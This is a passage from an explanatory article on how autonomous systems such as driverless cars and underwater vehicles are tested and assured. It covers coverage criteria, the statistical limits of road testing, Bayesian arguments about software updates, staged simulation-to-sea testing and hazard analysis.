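# End-to-end evaluation and testing of autonomous systems

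## Autonomous systems and conventional software assurance

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out its own actions towards a goal without continuous human control. Examples include driverless cars, uncrewed aircraft and software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. End-to-end evaluation judges the complete system, including its sensors, software, hardware and human users, by what it does in its surroundings, from the first requirements through to service. It builds on conventional software assurance, the methods engineers use to gain confidence in the software of aircraft and cars. Those methods rely on a written list of what the software should do, which nobody can complete for an autonomous system.

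### Autonomy, automation and AI

The US Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015), a plan for research into testing autonomous military systems, defines autonomy as the ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated before deployment. Plenty of machinery runs without an operator but lacks this ability. The strategy uses "automation" for machinery limited to the specific actions its designers gave it, usually fixed responses to well-defined tasks. An autopilot that holds an altitude is an example of automation.

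The line between automatic and autonomous systems is less clear in practice. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers systems that run on complex hand-written rules and systems that use machine learning, but excludes automatic systems "without complex rules". It does not define how complex the rules have to be. Testers need to know whether engineers could list in advance the situations the system will meet and the right response to each.

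The guidebook distinguishes autonomy, the delegation of a task to a machine, from AI, which is one way to perform the task. The two are measured differently. An AI component, such as software that detects pedestrians in camera images, is scored on how many pedestrians it finds in a set of pictures. A car with a good detector can still be dangerous if its brakes are slow. The Department of Defense wants the whole system, including its human users, judged by its effectiveness in its mission.

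The word "adaptive" causes confusion because people use it for three different things. A driverless car that slows down in the rain is reacting to its surroundings, but its software stays the same. If the manufacturer retrains the pedestrian detector and sends out the new version overnight, the car's behaviour changes between releases. A car that adjusted its own braking after each day's trips would be learning in use. The glossary of the 2015 strategy, borrowing from the National Research Council, puts reaction and learning under one definition, but testers need to distinguish them. Test results for a car that only reacts stay valid because its software hasn't changed since the tests. After an update, the results describe the previous version. With learning in use, there is no fixed version to test, and two cars from the same factory may come to behave differently. The term "adaptive system"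 is most useful for systems whose behaviour changes after the first tests, through updates, retraining or learning in use.

### How conventional assurance works

Engineers first write requirements for what the software must do, specific enough to check. They turn the requirements into a design and the design into code, then integrate the code on the target hardware. The aviation standard DO-178C codifies this process. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, to the people who must comply with it. Verification (checking that a system meets its written requirements) accompanies every step, because every step can introduce errors and testing at the end cannot add quality to a product.

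Testers derive their tests from the requirements and record which requirement each test checks. They test both normal and abnormal inputs. A tester who instead takes the expected answers from the code tends to confirm whatever the programmer wrote and cannot notice a requirement the programmer forgot, though writing tests this way is often easier.

Once every requirement has tests, analysts measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests ran. They must then explain any code that never ran. A test may be missing, a programmer may have added a detail that nobody recorded as a requirement, or the code may do something nobody wanted. Hayhurst and colleagues reason that if tests show that every intended function works, and coverage shows that the tests reached all the code, the software is unlikely to contain unintended functions.

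The required test coverage depends on what a software failure could do. Under DO-178B, a safety assessment assigns the software a level, with A the most critical. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. Level B also requires them to make every decision in the code come out both true and false, and level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Engineers then test the assembled product while the design can still change (developmental testing), and typical users later test it in realistic conditions before it enters service (operational testing).

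### One coverage criterion on a braking rule

Suppose a car's software has a rule to brake if the car is moving and either the camera or the radar reports an obstacle. The rule is a decision, and its three parts are conditions, which *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024), following DO-178C, defines as true-or-false expressions with no "and" or "or" inside them. To satisfy modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The strictest version, which *EQ-Robin* (2025) calls unique-cause MC/DC, requires a pair of tests for each condition in which only that condition differs and the outcome changes. Four tests are enough for the braking rule.

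| Test | Car moving | Camera reports obstacle | Radar reports obstacle | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | brake |
| 2 | no | yes | no | do not brake |
| 3 | yes | no | no | do not brake |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | brake |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the car's motion, tests 1 and 3 only in the camera's report, and tests 3 and 4 only in the radar's report.

The programmer might mistakenly type "and" instead of "or" in the rule, so that the car brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle. A weaker criterion requires only that each condition, and the decision, be true in at least one test and false in at least one other. Two tests satisfy it, one in which both sensors report an obstacle and one in which neither does. The faulty rule passes both of these tests but fails Test 1.

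Testing every combination instead would take eight tests here, and the number doubles with each added condition, while the minimum for MC/DC rises by one. Hayhurst and colleagues report a count of the logical expressions in five pieces of airliner equipment from 1995. Of roughly 20,000 expressions, about four fifths had a single condition, and two had 36 or more. With 36 independent conditions, testing every combination at 100 tests a second would take nearly 22 years, whereas MC/DC requires at least 37 tests.

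*Efficient Test Data Generation for MC/DC with OCL and Search* (2024) notes that DO-178C keeps the MC/DC requirement. The car industry also uses the criterion. *Annotating Control-Flow Graphs for Formalized Test Coverage Criteria* (2024) names ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, alongside the aviation standard. In *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Hayhurst and Veerhusen reported an industry survey in which many respondents called the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

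In its 2015 strategy, the Department of Defense called existing assurance methods "effective for countless currently fielded systems", though it gave no figures. Their clearest benefits are that they give engineers a reason to stop testing and leave a trail from requirement to test that an outside inspector can follow. They never amounted to exhaustive testing, and the strategy calls the belief that they did a "misguided assumption".

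Pilots and drivers also deserve some of the credit. The Department of Defense observed that certification often assumes a human operator will make up for the software's brittleness, its inability to cope with errors or new situations. Without the operator, the same software is riskier, even though its test results are the same.

The braking rule shows a second weakness, because in all four tests somebody sets "camera reports obstacle" to true or false by hand. A car whose camera failed to recognise people in wheelchairs would still pass. Testing the camera software in the same way does not help much if it is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numbers learned from example images. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, describe machine learning as producing programs that do a task without anyone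 constructing exact instructions for it. A neural network's code is mostly multiplication and addition with few branches, so a single photograph can run nearly all of it. Full coverage of the code therefore reveals almost nothing about which pedestrians the network will miss.

### A crossing and a parked van

A driverless car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 50 km/h. A parked van hides part of the pavement beside the crossing. The written requirement is to stop for any pedestrian the car's sensors detect at the crossing.

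Verification here is fairly simple. Testers put people in plain view at the crossing and check that the car stops. Validation means checking that the car does what is needed in real use, including where the requirements are wrong or incomplete. This requirement leaves out the person behind the van. If the car takes half a second to react and brakes firmly at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 9 from 30 km/h. If a child steps out 12 metres ahead, only the car that had already slowed to 30 km/h stops in time. Both cars meet the requirement up to the moment the child appears, but a careful human driver would have slowed anyway.

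The car's operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which it is meant to work: mapped city streets, say, at speeds up to 50 km/h, by day, without snow. The crossing lies inside that domain, so the maker's claims about the car cover it, whether or not anyone at the company ever thought about vans. A domain takes a page or so to describe and contains more situations than anyone could write down. (How much any number of tests can establish about the rest is a statistical problem with some discouraging answers.)

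A test oracle is the means of deciding whether the behaviour in a test was right. In conventional testing, the requirement supplies it. At the crossing, a collision is plainly a failure, but it is less clear how to judge a car that brakes hard when nobody is behind the van. "No collision" is a poor oracle by itself, since a car that never moves would always pass. Ellis and colleagues point out that an unnecessary stop probably does less harm than hitting a pedestrian, which suggests weighting the two errors differently. Somebody still has to choose the weights and decide how slowly a car may creep past a van before it becomes a nuisance or a hazard to the traffic behind.

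One simple test is to play recorded sensor data from the crossing through the car's software and check whether it commands the car to brake. The recording stays the same whatever the software does. In a closed-loop test, the car's actions change what it senses next. If the car slows down, it has more time to see around the van's bumper, and a pedestrian who sees it slowing may decide to cross. The 2015 strategy identifies people who make their own decisions in response to the machine as one reason the number of situations testers must consider is growing.

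Fidelity is how closely a test reproduces the conditions of real use. It can be high in one respect and low in another. On a closed track with a real van and a pedestrian dummy on a rail, the tyres and brakes behave as they would on the street, but the dummy never hesitates or turns back. A simulator can generate thousands of hesitant pedestrians, but its radar reflections from the van may be wrong.

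### The demand for new methods

Much of the early pressure for better test methods came from US defence research, where the lack of them was delaying systems the armed forces wanted to buy. A 2010 Air Force study, quoted in the Defense Department's 2015 strategy, concluded that engineers could already build highly autonomous systems but that nobody had suitable ways to certify them. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, called for new test techniques and noted that the autonomous technology then in the field had bypassed formal testing because of the urgency of recent wars.

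In *Test and Evaluation, Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems Challenge Exploration*, Clark, Kearns and colleagues at the Air Force Research Laboratory reported on a year-long effort to identify what made safety-critical autonomous systems hard to certify. They expected trust to move from the human operator to complex software, and called quantifying that trust and arguing for certification "daunting". Clark was a charter member of the working group behind the department's 2015 strategy.

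That strategy identifies four difficulties: there are more possible situations and decisions than any test programme can cover, the surroundings are unpredictable, interactions between parts produce behaviour that nobody intended, and operator and machine have to understand each other. The Department of Defense did not expect any single method to deal with all four. It proposed checkable requirements, evidence built up throughout design, monitoring during operation, and assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It also wanted most of the testing done before the finished system reached a test range. The department had an interest in solving these problems, since it hoped for autonomous agents "no longer restricted by the inability to be certified", but a regulator with no wish to field such weapons would face the same four difficulties.

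The Pentagon's developmental test office, DTE&A, sponsored its first workshop on testing autonomous systems in 2015 and held more in 2019 and 2022 to collect lessons and good practice. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) reviewed the field for an exchange meeting between the United States and Britain. The guidebook of September 2025 turned a decade of this work into advice for government test teams, including an end-to-end test process. The Department of Defense calls the guidebook a snapshot and expects to revise it often. The first gap listed in the 2015 strategy was a lack of verifiable requirements. Ten years later, the guidebook's summary of difficulties also starts with requirements, which it describes as often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable.

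## What theory says about the limits of testing

Even if the requirements for an autonomous system were complete and testable, there would be limits to what even the best testers could learn from testing it. Researchers give four main arguments for this. Much of the reasoning dates from work on aircraft and nuclear software in the early 1990s.

### Missing requirements and learned behaviour

Conventional assurance relies on requirements to define the expected results and on code coverage to expose functions nobody asked for. For a driverless car, the requirements cover only the situations somebody thought of. Code coverage also fails if a neural network makes the decisions, because the network's behaviour depends on numerical weights learned in training. A network that has learned to overlook people in wheelchairs has no extra branch in its code for an analyst to find.

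In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a 2018 study for the Pentagon, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues doubt that testers can sample the possible situations instead of listing them. A fair sample has to reflect how often each combination of surroundings, mission and machine state will occur in service, and for an autonomous system nobody is likely to know that. If the sample has the wrong mixture of situations, its average failure rate may not match the rate in service.

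The oracle is also weakest when a component faces a fault, which is when testers need it most. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study by Nikora and colleagues of systems with autonomous capabilities. Nikora and colleagues found that test procedures and expected results were easier to obtain for a component's normal functions than for its behaviour when something had gone wrong.

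Developers of neural networks usually measure accuracy on examples held back from training instead of code coverage. Ellis and colleagues warn that relying on this score means assuming that most future data will resemble the data already collected. They describe a program that learns to reach a goal square on a grid. If the goal square is always green in training, the program may have learned to head for green squares. It would then pass every test with a green goal, and the programmer would have no reason to suspect a problem.

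Ordinary software also has poor requirements. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a report on a workshop of specialists, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) accept that many of the problems they discuss also affect conventional systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, noted that software lacks the continuity that engineers in other fields rely on. A beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, but a program that handles the inputs 9 and 11 correctly may still fail on 10.

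Limited testing can be enough for conventional software because an engineer can often trace a wrong output to a line of code, and a pilot or driver can handle situations the requirements left out. Both safeguards are much weaker in an autonomous system with learned components. The difference is one of degree. Sparrow and colleagues accept that anti-lock brakes and smart cruise control, which compare a few sensor readings with simple thresholds, need no new test methods. The case for new methods gets stronger as the number of inputs grows and more of the decisions depend on learned weights.

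### Good components, unsafe systems

Suppose a car's pedestrian detector misses the pedestrian in 1% of video frames, and the car brakes too late only if the detector misses the same person in ten consecutive frames. If the misses are independent, like separate coin tosses, the probability of ten in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is small enough to ignore.

Now suppose that one pedestrian in 1,000 is invisible to the detector in every frame, perhaps because of an unusual coat, and that the detector misses everyone else at random in about 0.9% of frames. The overall miss rate per frame is still about 1%. But the car brakes too late in one encounter in 1,000, and a car in a city can meet 1,000 pedestrians in a few days.

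A component's score is an average over many separate trials, so it does not show how failures cluster. Accidents often happen only when several failures occur at once or in succession, so their probability depends on that clustering. Even exact scores for every component are therefore not enough to determine the system's accident rate.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA worked through the same problem for backup software. They imagine three teams that each write a version of a control program, with the computer following the majority. Each version fails once in a million runs, and the system fails when at least two versions fail together. If the versions fail independently, the probability of system failure is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per run, or about 10⁻⁸ per hour at one run a second. Without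 the assumption of independence, the hourly probability could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100, and testing each version separately cannot narrow that range.

Experiments suggest that separately written programs do not fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would produce. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the teams never speak to each other, because some inputs are hard for everybody. A pedestrian half hidden by a van is hard for both a camera and a radar to detect, so fitting both to a car helps less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest.

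Testers can measure the clustering directly in moderately reliable systems, as Knight and Leveson did, but Butler and Finelli show why they can't in very reliable ones. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. After 100 years of testing, the testers will most likely have seen no joint failure. If they conclude that the versions are independent, they will overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300.

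Engineers have long calculated the reliability of hardware from the reliability of its parts. This works well because hardware parts mostly fail from wear or outside disturbance, and designers can isolate each part with its own power supply, housing and shielding. They have no similar way to separate design errors. Littlewood and Strigini accept that using several different versions makes a system more reliable than using one. But nobody can justify claiming as large an improvement as there would be if the versions failed independently.

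A more practical objection is that a sensible tester would score the detector on whole encounters, not frames. That would solve the problem in this example, since about 3,000 encounters with different pedestrians and no late braking would give 95% confidence that the rate of late braking is below one in 1,000. But the test would no longer score the component alone. It would measure something closer to the complete system, and the required number of tests rises as the acceptable failure rate falls.

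A large fleet does not provide the missing independence either. Sparrow and colleagues point out that machines that share their design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, possibly at the same moment. Unlike human drivers, copies of one driverless car all have the same blind spots.

### Driving until the numbers are good enough

Testing the complete system on real roads avoids the problem of combining component scores, but fatal crashes are rare. Let r be the rate of deaths per mile, and assume that it is the same for every mile and that what happens in one mile has no effect on the next. The probability of driving m miles without a death is (1 − r) multiplied by itself m times, which for small r is very nearly e^(−rm). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, the testers must drive far enough that a car with a rate of r would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

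e^(−rm) = 0.05, and so m = −ln(0.05)/r, or about 3/r.

Human drivers in the United States had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3.0 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death, a figure that Kalra and Paddock (2016) made famous in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to drive that far.

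This is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would be involved in an average of three deaths over that distance, so it would almost certainly fail the test. A car would have to be more than four times as safe as a human driver to have even a 50% chance of passing.

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than putting an upper bound on it. The statistical error shrinks with the square root of the number of deaths, so testers would need to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20%. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety, at least for deaths and injuries.

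The requirements for aircraft are stricter. Butler and Finelli consider a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10⁻⁹. At that limit, its average time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, so it would take more than a million years, on average, to see one failure when testing a single copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. Littlewood and Strigini explain why the requirement is so strict. Even if a critical system has only 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 airliners has about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each airliner contains many critical systems.

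Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result for an observer who has no prior opinion of a program and watches it run for a time t without failing. Under their assumptions, the observer should give even odds that it will run for at least another t before it fails. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify even odds on the next thousand, but very little confidence in the next million.

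Finding and fixing faults doesn't overcome the limits of testing, because the common faults turn up first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the testers had run the program for 22 times its estimated average time to the next failure, and by the 130th the ratio had risen to 70. Each gain in reliability required proportionately more testing than the last. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

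The aviation standard dealt with the difficulty by prescribing good practice instead of setting a numerical target for software errors. Littlewood and Strigini think this falls far short of the assurance needed. Another standard, IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in industry, strongly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software. But according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

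Several people have objected that the numbers for cars are needlessly discouraging. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and airbags will still prevent many crashes from being fatal. Crashes are so much more common that about 1 million miles of driving would be enough, which 100 cars could cover by driving 10,000 miles each. Martyn Thomas (2016) replied that the cars must meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. Fewer crashes also need not mean fewer deaths. A car that avoids minor collisions but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian at high speed could have a lower crash rate than a human driver but a higher death rate.

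Others question the assumption of a fleet of only 100 cars. On the same list in 2025, Derek Jones calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. At that rate, they would cover 275 million miles in less than six months. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to show that a car is safe enough before anyone allows it onto the roads in large numbers. By the time 100,000 cars are driving around, somebody has already decided to allow them, and the public has carried the risk. I think this reply is decisive if the question is whether to permit deployment, but large fleets are still a good way to learn later whether that decision was right.

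Simulation on faster computers is another way to accumulate experience. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that simulation had made very long tests practical. The main doubt is then whether the simulated environment and the test oracle can be trusted. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, beyond which nobody could validate software. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence. A slow farm vehicle that is allowed one failure per 1,000 miles needs only about 3,000 failure-free miles by the same formula.

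### What prior evidence adds

The calculation for 275 million miles assumes that nothing is known about the car except how far it has driven. Developers know more than that, because they have verified parts of the design, run simulations and added safety monitors. Bayesian inference is a way to use this knowledge. Before the test, an assessor states a degree of belief, called the prior, and then updates it as results come in.

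A test with no failures changes beliefs slowly, so the answer depends heavily on the prior. Assessors often choose a prior for its mathematical convenience, and it may be more optimistic than they intended. To avoid this, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a belief that the evidence can support, such as "I am 90% confident that the car meets its design target". The method then finds the prior that fits this statement and gives the least favourable answer.

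In their main example, the design target is a death rate 100 times lower than the human rate. After a clean record, the least favourable prior puts the 90% on a car that only just meets the target and the remaining 10% on a car that is very slightly worse than a human driver. The odds in favour of the good car start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Each clean mile raises the odds a little. Writing θ for the prior confidence, p for the human death rate and ε for the target rate, the necessary distance is:

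n = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

With 90% prior confidence, this gives 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. With 10%, it gives 476 million. The two methods give about the same mileage when prior confidence is 50%, but they define "95% confidence" differently. Kalra and Paddock mean that a car worse than the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test, while Zhao and colleagues mean that the assessor should be 95% sure that this car is within the limit.

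The saving looks less impressive because most of the assurance came from the assessor's prior belief. Somebody who starts out 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver is already at least 90% confident that it is as safe as one. The 69 million miles raise that figure from 90% to 95%.

The 90% could come from a record of earlier successes, and Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives a formula for this. If an assessor starts with no knowledge of the success rate and then sees n successes in n attempts, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer would therefore need eight earlier cars that had all met the target to reach 90%. Showing by road testing that even one of them had met it would take about 27 billion miles without a death.

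Zhao and colleagues put more hope in the car's architecture. If a simple monitor without machine learning can stop the car safely whenever the main software goes wrong, engineers can verify the monitor by conventional means. This is plausible for some hazards but less so for the child behind the van, since the monitor has to detect a danger before it can respond.

The method also assumes, like Kalra and Paddock's, that the death rate is constant and that one mile does not affect another. When the record includes deaths, it can require many more miles than the classical calculation. Zhao and colleagues consider a record with 43 deaths and a claim that the car is 20% safer than human drivers. The classical calculation requires about 5 billion miles, while the conservative one requires 79 billion, even with 90% prior confidence. Strigini himself concluded in 2025 that strong claims remain hard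 to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence one could have beforehand.

### Evidence after an update

All these distances are valid only if the car stays the same throughout the driving. Miles driven before an update are direct evidence only about the old version, and the update may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no upper limit to the damage a bad fix can do, and that some large systems reach a stage where the next fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

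A company with 1,000 cars, each driving 200 miles a day, that releases new software every six weeks would cover 8.4 million miles with each version. If nobody dies, dividing 3.0 by that distance gives an upper limit of about 36 deaths per 100 million miles, 33 times the human rate. Even a version ten times as dangerous as a human driver would have a 40% chance of completing its six weeks without a death. To reach 275 million miles, the company would have to keep the software unchanged for almost four years. Paddock made a similar point about real test programmes in *New Testing Methods Urged for Self Driving Cars*, telling Automotive Fleet that even 10 million miles of fleet driving would not support statistical conclusions about safety.

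Discarding all the earlier evidence is surely too harsh, since most updates change little and some only add a new map of one car park. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to updates. The assessor keeps the 90% prior confidence in the old version, which has driven 69 million miles without a death, and adds a second belief about how likely the new version is to be no worse. The table shows how many more miles the new version must drive without a death before the assessor can be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. The last column converts those miles into six-week releases of the 1,000-car fleet.

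| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death | Equivalent in six-week releases |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | none |
| 99% | 19 million | about 2 |
| 80% | 170 million | about 20 |

Evidence from the old version carries over to the new one, but even a 1% doubt about the update can remain unresolved after release, because the old version's record cannot count against the possibility that the old car was excellent and the update spoiled it. Only miles driven by the new version can do that. With a longer record for the old version, an assessor can tolerate more doubt about the update. By the same formula, an assessor with 99% confidence in the update could approve it without further driving if the old version had driven about 93 million clean miles.

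In the last row, the new version needs 170 million miles, more than the 69 million that the old version needed from scratch. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor started with a 90% belief that the old version met the design target, but has only the weaker belief that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. An assessor who could justify the 90% belief afresh for the new version would again need 69 million miles.

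The same calculation applies if the software stays fixed and the company moves it to another city with different roads and weather. In both cases, much depends on whether anyone can justify a figure like 99%. In conventional engineering, designers can sometimes do so by changing one part at a time and isolating the parts so that a fault in one cannot spread. Retraining a neural network can alter all its weights at once, so a change meant to help it detect cyclists may affect how well it detects wheelchairs. An unchanged safety monitor offers some protection, but Zhao and colleagues caution that a new version of the main software also changes which failures the monitor has to catch.

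## Staged testing, from components to live exercises

Nobody can drive, fly or sail a complete system far enough to prove that it is very safe, so testers choose a small number of realistic tests and learn as much as they can from each. The Department of Defense sets out an end-to-end process for this in its 2025 guidebook. Testers run cheap tests in very large numbers to find where the system starts to go wrong, then run a few expensive tests to check the results of the cheap ones. They start with single components and finish with whole systems working alongside people.

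Parts of the idea are older. In 2009, Weiss, Roberts and Cross, in *The System Engineering and Test (TSET) Approach for Unprecedented Systems*, called for testers to take part in design instead of waiting for a finished product, since nobody can predict exactly how a new kind of machine will behave or what people will use it for. One of their examples, the Predator uncrewed aircraft, went from concept to deployment in under 30 months. It failed its operational evaluation but was an immediate success because it could send back live video. They thought that experiments before production might have prevented many of the Predator's early faults.

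### From a mission to a list of decisions

Engineers start from the mission and work out which decisions the machine has to make, what information each decision requires, how to judge whether it was good, and under what conditions the machine will have to make it. The Department of Defense wants testers present at this stage, because these requirements determine what every later test measures.

Suppose a navy wants an uncrewed underwater vehicle to search the approach to a harbour for mines. The vehicle follows parallel survey lines and scans the seabed with sonar. When the sonar picks up an object, the vehicle can carry on or turn back for a closer look. The requirements for that decision might be as follows. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.)

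| Part of the requirement | For the underwater vehicle |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to turn back for a closer look at an object |
| Knowledge needed | Sonar image, the vehicle's position, remaining battery charge |
| Criteria | Turn back for at least 90% of mines, and spend at most a fifth of the survey time on harmless objects |
| Conditions | Water 10 to 40 metres deep, currents up to 1 metre per second, a seabed of sand, mud or gravel |

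Without the limit on wasted time, a vehicle could pass by turning back for every rock.

The guidebook also uses an undersea vehicle as an example, and divides the vehicle's work into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Observing and acting involve physical sensors and motors in real water. Orienting (building a picture of the surroundings) and deciding happen entirely in software, so testers can run that software in a simulated sea, much faster than real time. The stages still depend on each other. A badly calibrated sonar gives the software a false picture, and a decision that makes sense given that picture can still be wrong.

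Tests range from cheap and simplified to expensive and realistic, and those that cover many situations can do so only by simplifying them. Fast simulation can cover trillions of scenarios, according to the Department of Defense. A slower simulation can run the software on the vehicle's own computer to check that it makes decisions in time. Testers can then add human operators at simulated control stations, before testing a real vehicle with simulated targets, then on a closed course, and finally in a military exercise.

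### One test cycle

The team first tests the sonar and the detector, the software that picks out mine-like objects in the sonar data. It runs 200,000 simulated passes, varying the distance to the mine, the type of seabed and the noise in the water. Over gravel, the detector finds 99% of the mines at 20 metres and 5% at 80 metres. The Department of Defense advises against running expensive tests in conditions like these, where the team already knows the system will succeed easily or fail. The useful conditions lie in between, where detection drops from 95% at 35 metres to 50% at 55 metres.

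The team therefore makes 60 passes at sea over dummy mines on gravel, at a distance of 45 metres. The simulator predicts 48 detections (80%), but the detector makes only 30. Chance alone would rarely move the count by more than about six, so something is wrong with the simulator or the sea trial.

The fault is usually in the assumptions or models behind the cheap tests. Here, recordings from the trial show the vehicle rolling in the swell, which smears the sonar image, while the simulated vehicle always stayed level. Engineers add the rolling motion to the simulator and rerun the whole batch, because the same error has probably affected the results in other conditions. The repaired simulator predicts that detection starts to fall at 25 metres instead of 35 and drops to 52% at 45 metres. The navy now knows it needs a better detector or more closely spaced survey lines.

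The repaired simulator matches the 60 passes, but this proves little, because the engineers repaired it to fit them. A fairer check is a new set of passes in conditions the engineers did not use in the repair, such as mud at 35 metres in a stronger current. If the prediction holds there, the team can widen the scope and begin another cycle.

| What the team tests | Cheap tests in bulk | Realistic check |
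|---|---|---|
| Sonar and detector | Simulated passes over mines | Passes over dummy mines at sea |
| Detector, navigation and decision software | Simulated surveys with currents and position errors | The same software on the vehicle's own computer, in real time |
| Complete vehicle | Simulated missions with faults and low batteries | Survey of a closed bay |
| Several vehicles and their operators | Simulated missions with lost messages | Naval exercise |

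Each test cycle determines the test conditions for the next. Even so, the Department of Defense cautions that testing the parts together will not expose every behaviour that emerges in real use. For example, two vehicles that work well alone might both turn back for the same object and block each other, and the team will see this only if a test brings both vehicles near such an object.

The process saves money only if the simulator correctly identifies which conditions are easy. If it predicts 99% detection on smooth sand because nobody modelled the ripples that hide small objects, the team will skip smooth sand and never discover the error. A cautious team would spend some of its sea time on supposedly easy conditions, although this goes against the department's advice to concentrate on the most informative ones. The team also can't use the failure rate from its sea trials to estimate the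 failure rate in service, because it deliberately chose difficult conditions.

### Keeping test data from the developers

A detector can pass its tests for the wrong reason. For example, a mine detector may learn to recognise the tow cables on the dummy mines in the developers' recordings, and testing it on more of those recordings would not reveal this.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, contains rules to prevent this in operational testing by separating data into four sets. Developers use training data to build a model and validation data to adjust its settings. They share a set of test data with the testers, so that both measure the finished model in the same way. Testers keep the fourth set, the independent test data, to themselves.

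The independent set must not contain any example from the other three sets. It must represent real operations, include both new and familiar kinds of example, and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. Its data can be real, synthetic or a mixture. Testers must also plan for the set to grow over time. It becomes less independent each time developers learn which examples their model failed. For the underwater vehicle, testers might hold back recordings of real mines from a harbour the developers have never visited.

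For now the manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, such as sonar images that people have marked "mine" or "rock". It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, and "other advanced types of AI". The rules therefore cover the vehicle's detector but would not cover software that had learned by trial and error when to turn back. The Department of Defense intends to update the manual when test procedures for the excluded technologies mature.

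The manual may change soon. The office that issued it, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), announced in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026) a plan to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals. It is unclear whether a revised manual has followed.

### Finding hazards when every part works

Running more tests does not help with a hazard that nobody thought to include in them. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for looking for hazards on paper before testing begins. It treats safety as a control problem, so it covers accidents in which no part fails as well as those in which one does. A 2018 handbook by Leveson and Thomas divides the method into four steps.

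Analysts begin by listing the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. For the underwater vehicle, one loss is a collision with a ship, and one hazard is surfacing beneath one. The resulting constraint is that the vehicle must not surface close to a vessel.

They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The operator on the support ship sends commands to the vehicle as sound signals through the water. The vehicle's software controls its motors and ballast. Depth readings and sonar images go to the software, and status messages go back to the operator.

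In the third step, the analysts ask how each command in the diagram could be unsafe. A command can be unsafe in four ways, and the table applies each of them to the command to surface.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The software does not give it | The battery runs down and the vehicle sinks |
| The software gives it when it should not | The vehicle rises beneath a ship |
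| The software gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The vehicle starts to rise before the support ship has moved away |
| The software stops it too soon or continues it too long | The vehicle stops rising just below the surface, where ships can hit it and nobody can see it |

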